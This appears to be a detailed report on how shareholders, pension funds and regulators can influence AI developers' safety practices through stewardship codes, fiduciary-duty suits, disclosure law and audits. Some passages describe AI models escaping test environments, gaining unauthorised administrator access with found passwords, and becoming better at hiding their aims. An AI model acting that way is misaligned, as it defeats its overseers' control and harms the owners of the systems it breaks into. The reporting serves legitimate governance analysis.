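When a private fund takes control of an unlisted company, an EU rule requires the fund's manager to disclose its plans for the business and their likely effects on employment. A private equity firm that buys a call centre to replace the staff with AI should therefore disclose this, though the rule does not stop it from going ahead.

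The EU's Shareholder Rights Directive requires asset managers and institutional investors to publish an engagement policy and report on it each year, or explain publicly why they don't. The policy should cover how they monitor a company's strategy, risks and social impact, how they vote and how they cooperate with other shareholders. The annual report covers their voting, their most significant votes and their use of proxy advisers. The directive concerns shares on regulated markets in the EU, so it may not apply to a stake in a developer listed only in New York, although most managers write one policy for all their holdings.

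UK managers follow similar rules inherited from the EU. Many also sign the UK Stewardship Code, a voluntary set of principles from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC). Managers with professional clients, except venture capital firms, must disclose whether they commit to the code and, if they don't, explain their alternative.

A new version of the UK Stewardship Code took effect on 1 January 2026. Signatories describe their policies and organisation every four years and report their activities and outcomes every year. They also explain how they address market-wide and systemic risks. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) reads the reports and can reject applicants, but a manager can satisfy the code without ever having discussed AI with a company.

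The new code defines stewardship by the long-term sustainable value it creates for clients and beneficiaries. The previous definition also included benefits for the economy, the environment and society. Managers can still report work on AI risks to society, but they now have more reason to explain how that work helps their clients.

### The 5% rule

Anyone who owns more than 5% of a US listed company's voting shares must disclose the stake. An investor that does not seek to influence control of the company can file a short form, Schedule 13G. Otherwise it must file the longer Schedule 13D, disclosing its plans and recent trades, and update it within two business days of any important change. Filing and updating the longer form would be a great burden for an index fund manager with stakes above 5% in hundreds of companies.

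In February 2025 the SEC's staff said that an investor may lose the right to report its stake on the short form, Schedule 13G, if it pressures management to adopt a particular policy, for example by making its support for directors depend on a change in social, environmental or political policy. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly stopped meeting companies while they worked out what the guidance meant.

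A manager that owns 7% of an AI developer can tell the company that it favours outside testing of frontier models, explain its voting policy and later vote against a director. But it takes a risk if it says it will vote against the director unless the company agrees to the tests. The guidance therefore weakens the most useful threat the largest managers have. A pension fund with 0.01% can still make this threat, though the company has much less reason to worry about it.

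Smaller investors can also cross the threshold together. If two funds with 3% each agree to vote the same way, they may count as a group with 6%. The SEC indicated in 2023 that shareholders do not form a group merely by exchanging views or talking to a company jointly. EU takeover law has a similar concept, "acting in concert", and the EU's markets authority has published a list of joint activities, such as raising an issue with a board, that do not by themselves count as acting in concert.

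### Antitrust claims

In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street. The states alleged that the managers had used their stakes in rival coal companies, and their membership of climate groups, to cut coal production and raise prices. The managers denied it. In August 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the claims to proceed, without deciding whether the managers had broken the law.

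The case creates a problem for universal owners, who have good reason to ask every AI developer to take the same precaution at once. A group of investors that owns shares in all the competitors and asks each to release fewer models looks a lot like the conspiracy that Texas alleges.

The legal risk of a joint demand depends on what investors ask for. A six-month pause would directly reduce output and could raise prices, while better protection against the theft of models would restrict competition very little. Investors can reduce the risk further by deciding independently how to vote and by asking governments for a common rule, since US antitrust law generally protects lobbying. The UK draft guidance, by contrast, suggests pension schemes may work together on systemic risks they cannot manage alone.

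### Arguments for the limits

Supporters of these limits point out that managers are investing other people's money. Most savers never chose their manager's views on AI, and many cannot easily move their pension. Labor Secretary Keith Sonderling said that plans must not invest "to advance political or social agendas". Morgan Lewis' *Summer 2026 ESG Investing Update* (2026) quotes a writer who wants the law to bar every consideration except retirement benefits, because each exception would lead to another. The Investment Company Institute, which represents asset managers, welcomed the November proposal as a way to preserve neutrality.

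A second argument is that a few index fund managers cast a large share of the votes at most big US companies, so if they agreed on how fast AI should develop, they would be making public policy without having been elected. The 5% rule at least lets other shareholders know when a large investor is trying to take control, and antitrust law protects customers from owners who would profit if rivals competed less. These arguments apply equally to managers who want AI companies to speed up.

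Opponents think the limits are political too. As You Sow makes this accusation in the title of *Proposed Labor Department ERISA Rule Puts Politics Ahead of Workers’ Retirement Security* (2026). Almazora cites Morgan Stanley's finding that sustainable funds returned a median 4.9% in the first half of 2026, against 4% for traditional funds, but half a year of returns is weak evidence about either kind of fund.

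A more serious objection is that vague limits also discourage legitimate work. A manager that presses an AI developer on safety has to pay its own lawyers if a state sues but keeps little of the benefit, so it may stay silent about risks that threaten its clients' returns. Clearer examples of what is allowed would reduce this fear without giving managers more power over companies.

### What the regulators check

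None of these regulators appears to test how pension funds or managers oversee AI risk at the companies they own. Their work on AI mostly concerns investors' own use of it. Professional Pensions' *TPR publishes guidance for schemes on how to use AI* (2026) reports that The Pensions Regulator issued seven principles in October for schemes that use AI. In 2024 the SEC penalised two investment advisers for false claims about their own use of AI.

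The closest regulators come to a test is checking whether managers keep their promises. In 2023 the asset manager DWS agreed to pay $19 million after the SEC found that it had misled investors about how it took ESG factors into account. Regulators could take similar action against a manager that advertised careful checks on AI developers and then skipped them. A manager that promised nothing would face much less risk of enforcement, so this approach may discourage managers from making commitments at all.

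The Pensions Regulator could probably go further under existing law. It already expects trustees to manage financially material systemic risks, so it could ask the largest schemes what they have concluded about AI and what their fund managers have asked AI developers. It would still judge the answers by their implications for pensions. Trustees could therefore meet all its expectations even if an AI system seriously harmed people outside the scheme, as long as the scheme's investments were barely affected.

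## What regulators require of boards and of investors with influence

Other laws apply to AI companies and to investors who gain influence over them. Some help investors who worry about AI risk, for example by letting shareholders sue directors who ignored warnings. But competition and national security laws can hinder these investors by barring them from the board meetings where they would hear about a dangerous model.

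### The directors' duty of oversight

Most large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts expect directors to watch for serious problems. This is called the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case about a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. Directors can breach it by failing to set up any system for bringing important risks to the board, or by having one and knowingly ignoring its warnings.

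Courts make it hard for shareholders to prove a breach of this duty. The law firm Goodwin (2019) explains that a board is not liable just because its reporting system worked badly. Shareholders have to show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they weren't doing their job or disregarded obvious red flags. If they succeed, the directors may have to pay personally, because a company's charter can excuse carelessness but not bad faith.

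The best-known successful claim, *Marchand v. Barnhill*, was brought by Jack Marchand, a shareholder in the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries. In 2015 the company sold products contaminated with listeria. Three people died, and the recall of everything it made nearly bankrupted the company, according to Dechert's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Caremark Claim* (2019). Marchand used his right to inspect company records, and alleged that managers had received ten listeria reports in the year before the outbreak and that the board's minutes mentioned none of them (VanHofwegen, in *Marchand v. Barnhill*).

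The directors answered that Blue Bell followed food safety regulations and that managers regularly briefed them on operations. Delaware's Supreme Court rejected both arguments in 2019. Managers had decided for themselves whether to mention food safety, as JD Supra notes, and following regulations didn't mean the board was monitoring safety. The court said a board must make a good faith effort, "i.e., try", to set up a reasonable monitoring system, according to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019). The case then settled for $60 million.

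### Applying the duty to a dangerous model

Suppose a listed AI developer hires testers, who report in January and again in March that its new model sometimes breaks into computers outside the test environment. The company releases the model in April. In June the model damages several customers' systems, and the company has to pay them $2 billion. Whether shareholders could successfully sue the directors depends on what happened between January and April.

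| What happened to the two reports | Likely result of a lawsuit |
|---|---|
| Managers kept them, and the board had no arrangement for hearing about model safety | Could go ahead, as in *Marchand* |
| The board received them, and the minutes show no discussion or response | Could go ahead, because the board may have ignored red flags |
| The board ordered a fix and believed managers who said it had worked | Probably fails, even if the fix was poor |
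| The board discussed them and decided that a delay would cost too much | Probably fails, unless the directors knew the release was illegal |

The last row matters most for AI. Under Delaware law, directors may not knowingly have the company break the law, however profitable that is, but they may take large, lawful business risks that turn out badly. Blue Bell had to comply with food safety laws. If no law forbids releasing a model that failed a safety test, the release looks more like a bad business decision.

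New AI laws could therefore strengthen the oversight duty without mentioning it. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state. A board that knew its company was breaking its own framework would be in a much weaker legal position than a board that had only accepted a risk.

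### Why these lawsuits usually fail

The claim belongs to the company, so a shareholder has to bring a *derivative* suit on its behalf. The board normally decides whether the company sues anyone. To sue without its approval, the shareholder must show that at least half the directors couldn't judge the claim impartially, for example because they would probably be liable themselves. The shareholder must do this with specific facts, before having the power to question witnesses or demand emails. Morris James' *Delaware Supreme Court Revives Fiduciary Duty Claims in Derivative Lawsuit* calls this a high but not insurmountable bar.

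Before suing, shareholders can inspect some company records if they have credible grounds to suspect wrongdoing, as Marchand did. In 2025 Delaware narrowed this right mostly to formal documents such as minutes and board papers, so shareholders probably could not obtain a safety researcher's angry messages to a manager.

In 2021 a Delaware judge let Boeing shareholders sue over two 737 Max crashes that killed 346 people, partly because no board committee had been responsible for aircraft safety. That case settled for $237.5 million. Boeing had created a safety committee by the time a panel blew off another 737 Max in January 2024, and a Delaware judge dismissed the lawsuit that followed (Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*). An AI company can likewise protect its directors by setting up a safety committee and keeping good minutes, whether or not its models become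 safer.

Winning also brings the investor very little money, because any payment goes to the company. If a company recovered $60 million, a pension fund that owned 0.01% of it would gain about $6,000. The suit covers only the company's own losses, so if the model in the example had done another $20 billion of damage to people who couldn't sue, the directors would owe nothing for it.

The threat of a lawsuit may still matter at companies where shareholders' votes achieve nothing. At Anthropic, for example, the founders' votes can't stop a shareholder from suing. But SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, which lets a listed company require shareholders to own up to 3% of its shares before they can bring a derivative suit. Very few pension funds own 3% of any company that large.

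### Lawsuits over AI

Lawyers at Akerman wrote in 2026 that no Delaware court had yet issued a final decision applying *Caremark* to a failure of AI governance (Law360's *Operational AI Washing*). Shareholders have started to file AI cases elsewhere. On 11 November 2026 Phil Rosen, an Alphabet shareholder, sued 13 of its directors and officers in a federal court in California. He alleges that they adopted an unlawful strategy of training AI on pirated works and extracting voiceprints from hundreds of thousands of hours of recorded speech (Bot Mutiny's *Rosen v. Pichai*, 2026). Apple's directors face a similar suit over copyrighted training material (Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement*).

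Both suits accuse directors of knowingly breaking the law, which gets around the courts' tolerance of business risk. Rosen also argues that the board ignored red flags, including what he calls a "tidal wave of litigation" (Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*). These claims are unproven, and the legality of training on copyrighted work is in dispute.

Asset owners use this route too. In September 2026 the pension fund for Oklahoma's law enforcement officers sued Alphabet's directors over repeated privacy violations, including the tracking of children and of users' locations (Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Sued by Oklahoma Pension Over Privacy Breaches* (2026)). An earlier case over Alphabet's antitrust violations suggests what such a fund might achieve. Alphabet settled that case in 2025 by agreeing to spend $500 million over ten years on compliance and to create a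 board committee for it. The committee is a bigger change to Alphabet's board than any shareholder proposal on AI has produced.

None of these cases concerns misuse of a powerful model or loss of control over one. A shareholder can't sue over a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet, and after a large enough catastrophe the company might have no money left to recover.

### What a listed company must disclose

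A US listed company must publish quarterly accounts, describe its main risks, and report certain events, such as a change of chief executive, within four business days. None of these events is specifically about dangerous behaviour by an AI model. A fact generally matters under securities law if a reasonable investor would consider it important to the investment, regardless of the danger to anyone else. A developer therefore might not have to disclose that a model nearly escaped its test environment if the escape would have cost the company little.

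Companies may often stay silent, but a statement that is literally true can still be illegal if it leaves out something that changes its meaning. Law360's *CVS Must Face Investor Claims Over AI Use Omissions* reports that a federal judge in New York recently let investors continue part of a case against CVS Health, a pharmacy and insurance company, on the basis that it had told "half-truths" about the effects of its use of AI.

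Describing a danger as hypothetical after it has happened can also mislead investors. Alphabet warned of possible privacy problems in 2018 without revealing that it had already found a flaw exposing users' data on its Google+ social network. A federal appeals court let investors sue over this, and Alphabet later paid $350 million to settle.

### Suing over a false safety claim

Suppose a developer tells investors that outside experts test every model before release, but it skipped the tests for two. Criminals use one of the two to attack a bank. When the skipped tests become public, the developer's share price falls from $100 to $90. A fund that bought 10,000 shares after the false statement could claim up to $100,000 if it can show that the statement was important, that the developer knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that the revelation caused the fall.

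If the company made the same claim in the registration document for its listing, investors in the offering normally wouldn't have to show that it knew the claim was false. A company about to list therefore has a strong reason to check every safety claim with the staff who run the tests, and also a reason to make fewer specific claims. A statement like "We take safety seriously" is usually too vague to sue over, but it doesn't help investors compare developers.

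These suits are a poor remedy for harm to society. Neither the bank nor a fund that bought shares before the false statement gets anything from them. The company pays the damages, so a diversified fund that still owns the shares is partly paying itself. The public may also learn less from such disputes in future, because the SEC decided in September 2025 to let companies list with rules that send investors' claims to private arbitration.

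### What Anthropic's listing revealed

Anthropic first gave the SEC a confidential draft of its registration document. The public version appeared on 26 October 2026, 24 days before the shares began trading. Its risk section ran to 69,800 words, more than four times the length of Meta's when it listed, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

The document described real incidents in which four Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more passwords, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. It also admitted that its models' abilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop,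 validate, and implement" safety measures.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, identifies two other warnings that investors could use. The first is that Anthropic may become less able to measure how well its models follow human intentions, because the models have become better at hiding their aims. The second is that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. An investor can now ask the company each year whether its measurements have become less reliable and which losses it isn't insured against.

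Mills called the document unusually candid, but Mowshowitz thought it mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that it contained little about the risks to everyone else. That is to be expected under securities law, because the document exists to inform buyers of the shares. A long list of warnings also protects the company, since investors find it hard to sue over a risk they were told about. The general warnings would have appeared in some form however safe the models were, so the incidents are more informative.

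Now that Anthropic is listed, it must regularly update its accounts and risk disclosures, so investors can track how spending pressure on the company changes. It still doesn't have to give them its safety test results.

### Competition law and board seats

Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a US antitrust law, forbids anyone from being a director or officer of two competing companies above a modest size, with exceptions where the overlap in sales is small. The ban applies without proof of harm. US regulators also apply it to a firm that puts different people on the two boards. A venture firm that has backed two rival AI developers can therefore normally put a partner on the board of only one. The ban would cover even a safety expert who joined both boards to compare the companies' precautions.

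The ban mentions directors and officers but not observers, so an observer seat used to look like a safe alternative. Microsoft got one at OpenAI after Sam Altman's return in November 2023. Over the next few months, regulators in the United States, the EU and the UK started examining the relationship between the two companies. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, telling OpenAI that the new board had made good progress and that an observer was no longer necessary. Apple had reportedly been about to take an observer seat too, but didn't. OpenAI said it would hold regular meetings with its main partners and investors instead.

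Neither Microsoft nor Apple said regulators were the reason, but the timing makes it likely that regulators played a part. The legal risk became clearer in January 2025, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department argued in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that companies can't avoid the ban by calling someone an observer.

In the same month the FTC published a staff report on three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The cloud companies had received shares or a part of the developer's revenue, and in some cases rights to be consulted or to limit the developer's work with others. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services. The staff worried that these deals could make it hard for developers to switch supplier, leave other developers short of computing power, and give the cloud companies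 sensitive information that their rivals couldn't get. The report didn't find that anyone had broken the law.

An investor needs much of the same information to oversee a company's safety as to compete with it. An observer who hears that a model failed a test for hacking ability also learns what the model can do and when it will launch. A financial investor could use this to argue for a delay, but Microsoft could use it to plan its own products. Microsoft named OpenAI as a competitor in its annual report a few weeks after it stopped attending OpenAI's board meetings.

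Removing such observers protects competition, but they are among the few outsiders with the technical staff to understand what they hear. The loss is probably small, because cloud companies profit from a developer's growth and nobody has shown that Microsoft used its seat to ask for caution. An investor with no competing business could still ask for an observer seat, perhaps only on the board's safety committee. A developer could also give sensitive details to an independent tester, who would tell investors only whether the company had kept its safety commitments.

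### Foreign investors in US companies

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments, reviews foreign investments for threats to national security. It can review any deal that gives a foreign investor control of a US business. Since 2020 it has also been able to review much smaller stakes in companies that have sensitive technology or data. These may include an AI developer if its technology is subject to export controls or it holds sensitive data on more than a million people.

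A small stake in such a company comes under review if it gives the foreign investor a board or observer seat, access to important nonpublic technical information, or a part in decisions about the technology or data. An investor would want these rights to oversee AI risk. A foreign fund that gives them up can often avoid the review, which is why the model venture contracts include wording that removes them.

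The committee can also make investors sell their stakes. Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by Saudi Arabia's state oil company, sold its stake in the AI chip start-up Rain in 2023, reportedly after the committee told it to. Some developers set their own limits on who can invest. When the bankrupt exchange FTX sold its Anthropic shares in 2024, Anthropic reportedly refused Saudi buyers on national security grounds.

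Sovereign wealth funds from the Gulf have since invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Keeping them out of the boardroom may make theft of the technology less likely, and a foreign government might well use its influence for purposes other than safety. But the same rules apply to a Dutch or Norwegian pension fund that only wants AI companies to be careful. Such a fund has more freedom with listed companies. Norway's fund can question Alphabet about AI as often as it likes, because an ordinary shareholder doesn't get the secret information or board seat that would trigger a review.

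A foreign LP in a US venture fund can also stay outside the committee's jurisdiction if an American manager makes the decisions and the LP sees no confidential technical information, even if the LP has a seat on the fund's advisory committee. A foreign pension fund that wants reports of serious AI incidents should therefore ask for a description of the harm and the company's response, without technical details of how the model works.

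### American investors in Chinese AI

US rules also limit outbound investment. Since January 2025 the Treasury has banned Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop AI for military, intelligence or mass surveillance use, or that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations (10²⁴ for models trained mainly on biological data). Americans must also notify the Treasury when they invest in Chinese developers of some less powerful systems. In December 2025 Congress passed a law that gives these restrictions a firmer legal basis and requires the Treasury to write new rules.

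These rules are the clearest case of a government using investors to reduce an AI risk, in this case the strengthening of a rival's military. They also stop American investors from gaining any say over how the most capable Chinese developers handle safety. An American fund may generally buy shares in a listed Chinese developer, but only if it gets no more than a minority shareholder's standard protections, which give it hardly any influence.

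An LP is exempt if it has committed no more than $2 million to the fund, or if the manager has given it a binding promise not to use its money for restricted deals. The second exemption gives American LPs a reason to demand a side letter about AI companies, and managers a reason to agree. The same letter could cover other AI risks, but the LP would have to negotiate those terms without this legal incentive.

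### Evidence from audits and AI laws

Investors can't test a frontier model, so they would benefit if governments required someone else to do so. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

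Under the schedule the companies agreed on in December, each is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

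The auditors report to the companies' boards, which agreed to review the reports independently (The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026)). None of the dated commitments requires a company to publish the reports. In an audit of a company's accounts, by contrast, the auditor addresses its opinion to shareholders as well as to the board, and a regulator inspects auditors of listed companies.

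The Accord also doesn't specify who may carry out an audit or what makes an auditor independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. One might hire the firm that designed its safety controls, or leave the largest risks out of the audit. The criticism is correct, though Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter standards.

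Laws on AI produce other evidence, and investors can see only some of it:

| Source | What it produces | What investors can see |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Audits of safety controls | Whatever the company chooses to publish |
| EU AI Act | Model evaluations, risk assessments and reports of serious incidents | Mostly summaries; regulators keep the rest confidential |
| California's SB 53 | Safety frameworks, risk assessments and reports of critical incidents | The frameworks and a summary of the assessments for each new model |
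| US securities law | Accounts, risk disclosures and lawsuits | Everything filed publicly |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to regulators. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Most of what the Commission learns will stay confidential, but a fine or an order to withdraw a model would become public. A listed company would also have to tell its shareholders about an investigation that could seriously affect its business.

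Findings from the Accord's audits may also reach investors indirectly. Once an auditor has warned a board committee about a dangerous model, the directors can't claim they weren't told. The warning should appear in board papers, which shareholders who suspect wrongdoing may be able to inspect. A company that announces it passed its audit risks a lawsuit if it leaves out an important failure. These risks give directors a reason to act on bad findings, but they might also lead a company to hire an undemanding auditor or keep the audit narrow.

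Investors can ask about the audits without waiting for a lawsuit. Five of the six companies are listed, so before their board committees meet in January, any large shareholder can ask who the auditor is, whether it helped to design the controls, which risks it will examine and whether the company will publish a summary. Investors in OpenAI can ask the same questions before they agree to provide more money.
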